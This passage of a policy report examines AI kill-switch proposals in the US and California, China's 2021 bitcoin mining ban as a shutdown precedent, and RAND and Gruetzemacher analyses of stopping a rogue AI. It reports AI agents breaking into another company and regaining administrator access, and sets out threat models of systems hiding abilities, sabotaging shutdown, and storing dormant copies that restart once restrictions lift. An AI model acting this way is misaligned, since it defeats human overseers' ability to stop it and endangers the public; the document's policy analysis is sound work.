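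The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company must comply if it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, as a service for others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions every year.

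A model in its first year on sale earned nothing the year before, so under a literal reading of the revenue rule, its developer might not have to comply until the following year, even if the model was the most capable in the world. DHS could close this gap by treating successive models as one system or by changing the definition.

Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running the model to produce answers or actions
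- end users' access to the system
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

DHS would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The department could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

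- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

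DHS would first consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, and its order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable and warn users. It would have to shut the model down but not delete it, because investigators would need its weights and records as evidence. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request to DHS would not suspend the order.

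A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. One earning $500 million a year from its system takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could not afford to refuse. One earning $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, and might lose less by paying the fine than by shutting down. The bill also lets the attorney general take the company to court, and a judge's order would be harder to treat as a business expense.

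It is doubtful that the bill would have applied to the July attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the attack began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. DHS could argue that the agents left the test when they attacked a real company, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that the bill also exempts other structured testing, which it does not define.

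Some exemption makes sense because testers deliberately look for models that hide their abilities or interfere with a shutdown, and companies would run fewer of these tests if finding such behaviour could bring a government order. Legislators could keep the exemption for behaviour that stays inside the test and remove it when the system affects anyone outside. Even with that change, DHS could not have ordered a shutdown before 20 July unless somebody had told it that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it.

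### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a simpler rule. He said his AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and would let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

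Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad requirement. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action further.

Leaving the decision to the company avoids giving a government official power over commercial software, but it relies on the company to act against its own interests when its product is doing harm. In July, OpenAI had the arrangement that Kennedy described, and the people who could have stopped the test on 27 June decided to let it run.

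### California's order and the laws before it

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of certain powerful models to maintain the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. The law sets a high threshold for which incidents companies must report, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

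The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also includes a stop requirement. Article 14 requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system, such as one used to select job applicants or decide who receives credit, be able to bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure. This gives control to the person supervising a particular use of AI, such as a recruiter whose software has begun rejecting every applicant. The article does not set out a procedure for a government to halt a model everywhere.

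On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed an executive order that revived the idea he had vetoed. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that the order gave state agencies until 16 November to say whether a kill switch was feasible, but did not impose one. The agencies also had to consider placing independent auditors inside AI companies and requiring reports of loss-of-control incidents. La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado* adds that the order raised the possibility of having an independent organisation continually check that the switch worked.

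The resulting recommendations go further than a feasibility study. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that, under the proposal, the state could order an immediate halt if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. The order would take effect before any court reviewed it, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. Unlike the federal bill, the proposal would let officials act before an incident.

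The recommendations also address the failure to notice the incident, which was the main problem in July. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that companies would have to demonstrate that they could shut down their models, and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Licensed auditors would test the models. An auditor at OpenAI might have questioned the decision of 27 June, but a 48-hour deadline would not have helped until the company recognised that it had an incident to report.

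Auditors may hesitate too. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The panel therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own.

### Where the proposals stood at the start of December 2026

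None of the three proposals had become law.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a switch | Companies above the cost and revenue limits | Sellers of advanced models | Developers of large AI systems |
| Who can decide to use it | The company or DHS | The company | The company or state officials |
| When the government can step in | After a covered incident | It cannot | Before or after harm, if the danger is imminent |
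| Latest known step | In a House committee in late November | Blocked from fast passage on 16 September | Draft legislation ready in late November |

Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and sponsors must reintroduce them. The bill's prospects may improve in January, when Lieu becomes the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate.

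Those majorities could pass a bill in the House but could not override a presidential veto, which takes 290 votes there if every member votes. President Donald Trump has dismissed fears about AI as a hoax. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that support from both parties will create openings for legislation but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

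California could move sooner. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena) reports that Governor Newsom said in late November that his administration had drafted the legislation and that he wanted it passed before he left office. Legislators were due to return on 7 December. The state's attorney general had also sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. If the state wins, companies will have a stronger financial reason to stop a dangerous system without waiting for an order.

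### Objections and replies

Paul objects partly to breadth, and the federal House bill avoids much of that problem by covering only very large systems. But a hospital's prescription software may run on one of those systems. If DHS ordered the developer to shut that system down, the software would stop working, even though the hospital had done nothing wrong and had no kill switch of its own.

The House bill allows for less drastic orders and tells DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. When the danger comes from a few accounts, an official could suspend those customers' agents and leave the hospital's software running. If the model itself is the danger, the hospital needs an alternative that already works, but the bill does not require the hospital to maintain one.

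A second difficulty is that an AI system or a human attacker might disable the switch. In its report, OpenAI warns companies to expect models to attack the systems that control them, and recommends several independent safeguards so that no single failure defeats them all. Under the House bill, interference with a shutdown is grounds for an order. That would alert officials, but ordering a company to use a broken switch would achieve nothing. California's idea of regular independent checks is more useful because they could reveal the fault before an emergency.

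A working switch could also be misused. Anyone who gained control of it could cut off millions of users at once, and an official could use it to punish a company the government disliked. Lieu's bill offers some protection by requiring a report to Congress and allowing a court to review each order, but a wrongful order could still keep a model offline for days or weeks before a judge ruled on it.

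The July incident lends some support to the objection that another model could take over the work. On 19 July, agents running a different experimental model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI eventually had to shut down a family of models, the models derived from them and a version it had overlooked. An order that named only the main model would have left some of these running.

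In July all those models belonged to one company, so one decision could cover them. If an agent could send its requests to several companies' models, as Nguyen described, DHS would need an order for each company. The high thresholds in Lieu's bill help a little, since only a few companies are likely to operate models of that size. But the mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example would probably earn too little for the bill to apply.

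Lieu argued in August that Congress should pass the bill soon because models whose developers keep the weights to themselves were already hacking other companies. "We need to get this bill across the finish line this year", he said (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). A developer can stop such a model by stopping its own servers and those of the cloud companies that run it under contract.

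If a developer has published the weights, anyone with suitable chips can run a copy. The House bill requires DHS to consider how companies release their weights when it decides whom to cover, but it doesn't specify how a developer could stop copies on other people's machines, and it doesn't mention electricity. These copies are the clearest example of the gap Colgan and colleagues found between deciding on a shutdown and carrying it out.

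## China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining: cutting power to machines in many places

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for cutting the power to scattered copies of a published model. China had nearly half of the world's bitcoin mining when it cut off electricity to its mines. Worldwide mining fell by more than a third in a month but had almost recovered by the end of the year.

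Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside write in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that nobody can permanently shut bitcoin down because many people are invested in keeping it going. They expect some people to defend AI systems in the same way.

### What mining machines do

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no bank or government runs. Computers around the world keep a shared record of payments and add a new batch, called a block, about every ten minutes. To add a block, a machine has to find a number that passes a mathematical test, which it can only do by guessing. The owner of the successful machine receives new bitcoins and the fees on the payments in that block. This competition is called bitcoin mining, and the machines' owners are called miners.

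Hash rate is the number of guesses that machines make per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second. A miner's chance of winning each block equals their share of the world's hash rate.

Electricity is bitcoin miners' main running cost, and the reward is the same wherever they operate, so they look for the cheapest power. Fortune (2021) reported that miners were using around 121 terawatt-hours a year, enough to power the Netherlands.

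### How China cut the power

On 21 May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading. Reuters' *China vows to crack down on bitcoin mining, trading activities* (2021) describes the crackdown as part of an effort to fend off financial risks. According to the South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*, the government also wanted to meet its targets for clean energy and carbon emissions. Neither aim required China to end bitcoin in other countries.

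Local authorities then had to find the mines. Sichuan, a south-western province with plentiful hydroelectric power, had been lenient towards miners until Friday 18 June. That day, provincial officials ordered the state electricity company to close 26 suspected mining companies by Sunday, Ye and Feng report in *China’s cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop to mining*. Electricity suppliers had to investigate their other customers, cut off any miners immediately and report back within a week. Officials also told local governments to carry out a "dragnet-style investigation", according to Hong Kong Free Press (2021).

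The officials had prepared by asking state-owned power companies earlier in June how many mines they supplied and how closing the mines would affect the local hydropower business, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply for 26 bitcoin mining*. The 26 companies had registered with the government and set up in designated industrial zones, so they were easier to find than miners who bought electricity privately from small power stations. As a result, the miners who had cooperated with the authorities lost power first.

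These officials had a direct way to make an electricity company disconnect a customer, which American officials lack, according to Colgan and colleagues' paper. The cut also did little harm to the public, since no hospital or pumping station relied on a bitcoin mine. A few officials gave the order, but the staff of the world's largest electricity company carried it out.

### The fall and the recovery

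The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research group, has the best data on where miners work. It collects the data from mining pools, whose members combine their machines and share the rewards. China's share of world hash rate had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). In June the world's hash rate fell by 38%, and Rauchs (2021) concludes in *Geographic shift* that Chinese miners stopped work at the same time.

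Hash rate fell to a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By 21 December it had reached 193.64 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248.11 EH/s. The one-day low probably exaggerates the fall, because analysts estimate hash rate from the number of blocks miners find, which can be low on a given day by chance.

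The table shows each country's share of world hash rate. The 2026 figures come from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), which uses different methods from Cambridge's and was published by a company that sells services to miners.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| China | 46% | 0% reported | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
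| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | about 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

These shares make the move abroad look larger than it was. If all of China's 46% had shut down and nobody elsewhere had added a machine, the American share would still have risen from 16.8% to about 31% (16.8 ÷ 0.54). American mining also grew, from 26.18 EH/s in June to 42.74 in August and 70.97 the following January. Some of the added machines came from China and others were new, but the Cambridge figures do not separate the two.

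The evidence that machines moved to Kazakhstan is more direct. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) reports that trucks loaded with machines crossed the border from China, and that owners looking for somewhere to plug them in flooded local mining companies with calls. Kazakhstan's hash rate peaked in October 2021. Then power failures and a week-long internet shutdown interrupted mining, and the government raised taxes and began to pursue unregistered miners. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan had dropped out of the top ten mining countries.

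### The mining that stayed in China

Reported mining in China was zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 30.47 EH/s in September, or 22.29% of the world's total. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubted that anyone could find or build that many secret sites in a month. It thought many miners had probably kept mining throughout, using services that made their machines appear to be abroad, and had later felt safe enough to connect through servers in China. In August, Ireland and Germany together had more than 9% of reported hash rate, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

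A rough calculation supports this explanation. If China had 46% of world hash rate and the total fell by 38%, Chinese machines supplying about 8% of the original total may have kept running, or roughly one Chinese machine in six. The real number could be quite different, because miners in other countries were adding machines at the time and the pools that supply the data cover only about a third of world hash rate.

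Underground miners used electricity from outside the public grid and spread their machines over many small sites, but they have not escaped enforcement completely. China's share of global bitcoin mining was still about 14% in late 2025, according to TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025), and had fallen to 12.2%, or about 115 EH/s, by mid-2026. Philpot attributes the decline to enforcement in Xinjiang, although mining was also shrinking worldwide because bitcoin's price had fallen.

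If the remaining machines use about 20 joules per trillion guesses, a plausible figure for recent models, they draw 2.3 gigawatts of electricity, more than twice as much as the gigawatt data center that Shannon Miller compared with Boston. Five years after the ban, the Chinese authorities have either not found these machines or not chosen to disconnect them.

### Why the network survived

Bitcoin's software adjusts to the number of machines mining. After every 2,016 blocks, normally about two weeks, it makes mining harder or easier so that blocks again take ten minutes on average. If half the machines shut down, blocks take about 20 minutes until the next adjustment. Payments are slower in the meantime, but they still go through.

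| Hash rate lost | Average time per block | Longest wait for the next adjustment |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 38% | 16 minutes | 23 days |
| 50% | 20 minutes | 28 days |
| 90% | 100 minutes | 140 days |
| 99% | almost 17 hours | 1,400 days |

The last row describes a network that has nearly stopped. If governments cut off 99% of the machines at once, the next adjustment could be almost four years away, and it could make the test at most four times easier. Bitcoin's users might agree to change the software sooner, but they would have to organise the change during the emergency. China's ban was much less severe than this because the country had less than half of the world's machines.

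Miners in other countries also had a reason to replace the lost machines. Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* that the total reward does not depend on how many machines compete for it. A miner with 1% of the world's hash rate before a 38% fall has about 1.6% afterwards and, once the software has adjusted, earns about 60% more bitcoins with the same equipment.

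His income in dollars depends on the price, which fell from nearly $65,000 in April 2021 to as low as $32,309 in June, partly because of the crackdown. At that price he would have earned about 20% less than in April, even with the extra bitcoins, but he would have earned much less still if the Chinese miners had stayed. Ibañez and colleagues expect hash rate to recover from a ban only if the ban does not permanently lower the price. A government might therefore do more damage to the network by reducing demand for bitcoin than by disconnecting machines. In the year to mid-2026, the price fell to about half its peak, and world hash rate fell about 12% below its peak, mostly because older machines no longer earned enough to cover their electricity.

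The machines were also easy to move. They need few staff, and some run in shipping containers without a grid connection. Chinese miners already moved them every year to follow cheap hydroelectric power. During the rainy season of 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%, according to Rauchs. In 2021 the miners had to find sites in other countries, but they knew how to pack and restart the machines.

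A country can lose most of its mining with little effect on the global network. Philpot reports that Iran's hash rate fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes on its military and energy infrastructure in February 2026. Iran had less than 1% of the world's total.

### How far AI resembles bitcoin

Hendrycks and colleagues mention bitcoin in an appendix that answers common questions about AI. In another answer, they write that governments could feasibly track the high-end chips needed to develop AI, much as they track uranium. The two answers are compatible if the first is about existing AI systems and the second is about building new ones.

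A mining machine can run alone in a shed. The chips that train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, have to exchange results constantly, so companies put thousands of them close together and link them with fast cables. The 12 data centers with on-site power that Occam Edge is tracking would average nearly 900 megawatts each. At 500 chips per megawatt, a site of that size would hold about 450,000 chips, which would make it hard for officials to overlook and impossible for the owner to move by truck.

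An AI site would also be expensive to replace. The investment firm CoinShares estimates that AI infrastructure costs about $8 million to $15 million per megawatt, compared with $700,000 to $1 million for bitcoin mining (Frances, 2026, *Bitcoin News Today*). At those prices, a 900-megawatt AI site would cost between $7 billion and $13.5 billion. The owner could ship the chips abroad, as the Chinese miners did with their machines, but would need a building there with enough power and cooling. Such sites are scarce enough that listed mining companies have signed contracts worth more than $70 billion to provide AI and similar computing, often at places where they used to mine.

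Interruptions also disrupt AI work more than they disrupt mining, so cutting power to a training site could set a developer back by months if no other large site was free.

Running a finished model takes far less equipment. Models are commonly compressed to half a byte per weight, at which size a model with a trillion weights fills 500 gigabytes. Eight data-center chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold it, and a server with those chips draws about 10 kilowatts. A model with 30 billion weights fills 15 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end gaming graphics card.

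| What runs | Chips | Electricity |
|---|---:|---:|
| A large planned AI data center | about 450,000 | 900 megawatts |
| One copy of an open-weight model with a trillion weights | 8 | about 10 kilowatts |
| One copy of an open-weight model with 30 billion weights | 1 | under half a kilowatt |

The power supply of the data center in the first row could run 90,000 of the servers in the second. Chinese officials looked for mines partly by tracking electricity use, but a single 10-kilowatt server would be hard to distinguish from a small workshop that way.

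An open-weight model is in one way harder to stop than bitcoin. A bitcoin network with 1% of its machines would barely work, but a single surviving copy of a model has all the abilities of the original, and its owner can make more copies. Many copies working together, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, would still need many chips, so cutting off most of the chips would limit how much they could do.

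Bitcoin gives people a reason to keep it running by automatically paying anyone who runs a machine, including people who care nothing about the currency. The host of an AI model gets no automatic payment and needs some other reason, such as finding the model useful or selling its work. A rogue agent might supply a reason by paying for its computers with stolen money, as the agent in the colocation example could. Governments would probably also be less welcoming to a system that attacked hospitals than Kazakhstan was to the miners in 2021.

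The comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues is therefore strongest for published models that many people use and consider safe, and weakest for a frontier model still in training. China's ban supports the claim that a state that controls its electricity supply can stop most of the machines it can find within days, but cannot on its own end a network that people in other countries want to keep. To end the bitcoin network, Beijing would have needed other governments to cut the power at the same time, and those gaining the miners' business had little reason to do so.

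## RAND's study of stopping an AI everywhere at once

China could not end bitcoin mining by itself, because miners could restart their machines in other countries. Governments would face the same problem with a rogue AI that had copied itself around the world, and they would have far less time to negotiate. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who thinks switching off a single building could be trivially easy, is much more pessimistic about this case. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three options the United States might use alone at short notice: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and AI built to fight AI. He doubts that any of them would work reliably.

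### What Vermeer assumes and leaves out

Vermeer assumes that the AI system has spread around the world, or soon will. He also assumes that officials already know it is an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. His paper therefore skips the problem of noticing, which caused most of the delay at OpenAI in July 2026.

He supposes that the system might be able to survive without people to maintain it. This is an unusually hard case, because the usual argument for pulling the plug relies on the machine's dependence on people.

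Vermeer considers only options that could reach the whole world and that the United States could carry out quickly and alone. Cutting power to data centers does not qualify, because it stops only the machines at those sites. But he thinks local measures are probably a critical part of any overall strategy. He writes that if officials could identify the right targets, they might cut power to a group of data centers or a region instead of using a nuclear pulse.

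Because of these restrictions, Vermeer's pessimism applies only to one country acting alone and in a hurry. Twenty governments might achieve a great deal by each shutting down their own data centers on the same day, but he does not assess that option because it would need agreement in advance.

### Harm to the AI compared with harm to people

Vermeer sets a test for the nuclear option that applies equally to a power cut. The measure must damage the AI's ability to threaten people more than it damages people's ability to keep responding.

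Suppose, for illustration, that a blackout leaves the AI system with 40% of its capacity to act and people with 20% of theirs. The system has lost more than half its capacity, but it is now twice as strong relative to people as it was before (0.4 ÷ 0.2). If the blackout left the system with 10% and people with 50%, its relative strength would fall to a fifth of what it was (0.1 ÷ 0.5). People would suffer badly in both cases, but only the second blackout would improve their position against the system.

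The speed of recovery matters too. Vermeer warns that an AI system might have shielded robots that survive an electromagnetic pulse, or might restore itself from backups. If it recovered in a week and the telephone network took three months, people would be worse off for most of that time.

Even a blackout that people can easily bear may fail. If the AI system runs on its own generators, the blackout weakens only the people trying to stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly notes that the simple shutdown argument depends on people being able to interrupt a dangerous system "without creating an even greater hazard".

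### Electromagnetic pulses

A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires on the ground and can damage the electronics connected to them. According to Vermeer, each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. It would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

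The effect is very uncertain even within those areas. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and data centers may be among the better-shielded buildings. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer concludes that nobody could find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

Power lines are more exposed than computers inside a building, so a pulse might stop the AI system mainly by causing a blackout. Data centers whose generators survived would then keep running while nearby homes lost power, a poor result by Vermeer's test.

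Other countries would also see what looked exactly like the start of a nuclear war. They might respond with their own weapons unless the United States had convinced them of its intentions beforehand. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all the conditions for using pulses successfully could be met.

### Closing the internet

Shutting down the internet would be meant to stop the AI system from copying itself further and coordinating its existing copies. Those copies would remain, and people would have to find them without the internet while banks, emergency services and factories struggled to work without it.

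The internet has no central switch because it consists of about 200,000 separately managed networks that exchange information about where to send data. Vermeer thinks most of the large companies connecting these networks are probably outside the United States. The US government might be able to cut the country's internet off from the rest of the world by controlling the American companies, but that would not shut down the internet elsewhere.

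The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, is more centralised. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of it, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. Vermeer considers this possibly the most practical target, but stored copies of the directory would keep most names working for about a day. More importantly, names exist for people's convenience, and a capable AI could use the numbers instead. A shutdown would cut people off from most websites but might barely affect the AI, so this option could easily fail Vermeer's test.

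Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, and a small group that ordered it would need many others to carry it out. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned. A few large exchanges carry much of the traffic, so losing them would slow the internet badly. But satellites, connections within countries and the private networks of large companies would still carry data. Vermeer estimates that disconnecting the exchanges would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, as well as near-unanimous international agreement.

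Slowing the internet would still help somewhat, because a one-terabyte model that takes minutes to send over a fast connection would take more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. But copies already running could coordinate with short messages, which need very little bandwidth.

### AI built to fight AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of AI that people might release against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they do not exist yet and he calls them highly speculative.

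Security specialists seem to hold a similar view. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, says most of them believe only AI can deal with the harm from models that anyone can download.

A hunter must be capable enough to defeat the rogue AI and still obey people. Vermeer suspects these requirements may be incompatible, because restrictions that keep the hunter under control could also make it lose. Vermin would be easier to remove after the crisis if they had a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it against them.

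People could run the hunter AI on whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have only stolen computers. They would lose this large advantage if they had already cut the data centers' power. Vermeer suggests using AI tools first, then restricting the internet, with nuclear pulses as a last resort.

### RAND's exercise with simulated officials

Vermeer's paper assumes that officials know what is attacking them, but he and three colleagues also ran an exercise in which the players did not know at first. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, held over two months starting in spring 2025.

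Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players, who took the roles of senior national security officials advising the president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in the fourth run. The others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In the first half, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were happening in other countries, but nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the organisers told the players that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories for unknown reasons.

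The players' responses depended mostly on who they thought was behind the attack. If they suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they thought the United States would have to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States would find it very hard to prepare for war with China while asking for its help.

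The players identified some steps that made sense whoever was behind the attack, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating possibly compromised data centers, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. This is a good argument for preparing local shutdowns, since officials could order them before knowing who the attacker was.

The players thought the government was poorly equipped to shut such systems down. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or which infrastructure to unplug first. They would also have needed help from the companies that made and operated the machines, some of them abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, but players in two runs worried about security and civil rights.

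Players in two runs also disagreed about what the public should do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy potentially dangerous machines. Others replied that people acting on their own might destroy equipment the country needed for its recovery. Outsiders might well have the courage to wreck a machine but not know whether it was the right one.

An exercise like this cannot show which responses would work, and the organisers chose to keep the attacker hidden for a week. But that length of time is plausible. OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face, even though it had records of what they had done.

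### Gruetzemacher's three classes of response

Officials who knew they faced a rogue AI would still have to decide how much to shut down. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University who had reviewed Vermeer's paper, proposes a framework for that decision. He starts from an AI system's survival dependencies, meaning what it needs to keep running, and lists data centers, networks, robots, factories and power supply. A system would need all five to operate around the world, but it might survive in one region with fewer.

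He divides responses into three classes according to how much infrastructure people shut down.

| Class | What people shut down | Likely cost of the response |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data center | Limited disruption |
| 1 | Groups of data centers, parts of the network, or robots | Severe economic damage and possible failure of supply chains |
| 2 | Power and production over a wide area | Catastrophic loss of medical care, food and water, perhaps for billions of people |

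Gruetzemacher doubts that many emergencies would involve only two or three data centers. A system that had spread beyond one site would probably have spread to many, so officials might have to move suddenly from a small response to a very large one.

He thinks they should do so only when the AI system threatens roughly as much damage as the shutdown would cause. To apply this rule to a power cut, they would need to know how much damage a blackout does. The next section examines this using the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

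### Circuit breakers and deliberate escalation

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidents from attacks by an AI system working against people. In an accident, several AI systems might react to one another faster than anyone could supervise them. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic stops that people install in advance and can easily reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading becomes unsafe.

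Against a hostile system, he recommends deliberate escalation, in which officials begin with limited measures and authorise harsher ones if those fail. They would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone, because a hostile system could exploit an early reset.

The technician in the colocation example had to decide whether to believe a stranger on the telephone. A circuit breaker would help with this problem because it acts on a measurement, not on a caller's word. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has been working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

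The drawback is false alarms. A breaker that trips by mistake on one day in 1,000 would shut down a data center unnecessarily about every three years, which the owner could probably tolerate. If the same breaker controlled a national grid, it would black out the whole country just as often. Gruetzemacher therefore thinks Class 2 shutdowns should generally require a decision at the highest political level. He allows an exception for breakers with extreme thresholds, in case an AI system has left officials unable to act.

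A breaker can also fail to trip. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a startup that paused testing after a kill switch failed to stop a rogue agent. Gruetzemacher proposes designing breakers so that any fault in them disconnects the machine.

His framework is weaker on telling accidents from attacks. He does not cover how people would detect an incident or verify what was happening, which he acknowledges is a serious gap. The July 2026 attack shows that the distinction can be hard to draw. OpenAI's agents deliberately broke into another company, but OpenAI did not report any resistance when staff shut them down. An official who saw only the break-in might have treated the agents as hostile and kept escalating, even though stopping the tests was enough.

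### Keeping the machine off

The weights survive a power cut, so the AI system may start again when the power returns. Gruetzemacher writes that ending a shutdown without first removing the threat "essentially resets the clock". He calls this removal threat neutralisation, and thinks it could be extremely difficult if the system is hostile.

A system could return without planning to if people or ordinary software restarted the programs that had been running before. A hostile system might also have hidden dormant copies of itself. Gruetzemacher imagines one that stores pieces of its weights on many people's devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects that people are lifting the restrictions, it restarts the system. He concedes that a system scattered like this might run extremely slowly, but it would have more information about how people respond than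 it did the first time.

People would have to find every copy. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and investigators have a 99.9% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding them all is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. With 10,000 copies, it falls to about 1 in 22,000.

A surviving copy is dangerous only if it can run. The largest models need data-center chips, so officials could inspect each data center before reconnecting it. They could not inspect every home computer that might hold a smaller model.

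Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" until investigators have checked them. Officials could also disconnect the networks before restoring electricity. Homes and hospitals would then have power, but it would be harder for any surviving copies of the AI to spread or work together. He thinks Vermeer's hunter/killer AI would be more useful at this stage than during the first emergency, when people need to stop the system as fast as possible.

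Replacing the affected computers and networks would give people almost complete confidence that the system was gone. Leaving some of them off permanently would also work. Gruetzemacher doubts that people would do either unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. A rogue AI that survived would probably stay quiet, and people would be very tempted to reconnect everything. In July 2026, OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding a serious compromise, though it had far less to gain from restarting than a country without a working internet would.

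### What governments could prepare

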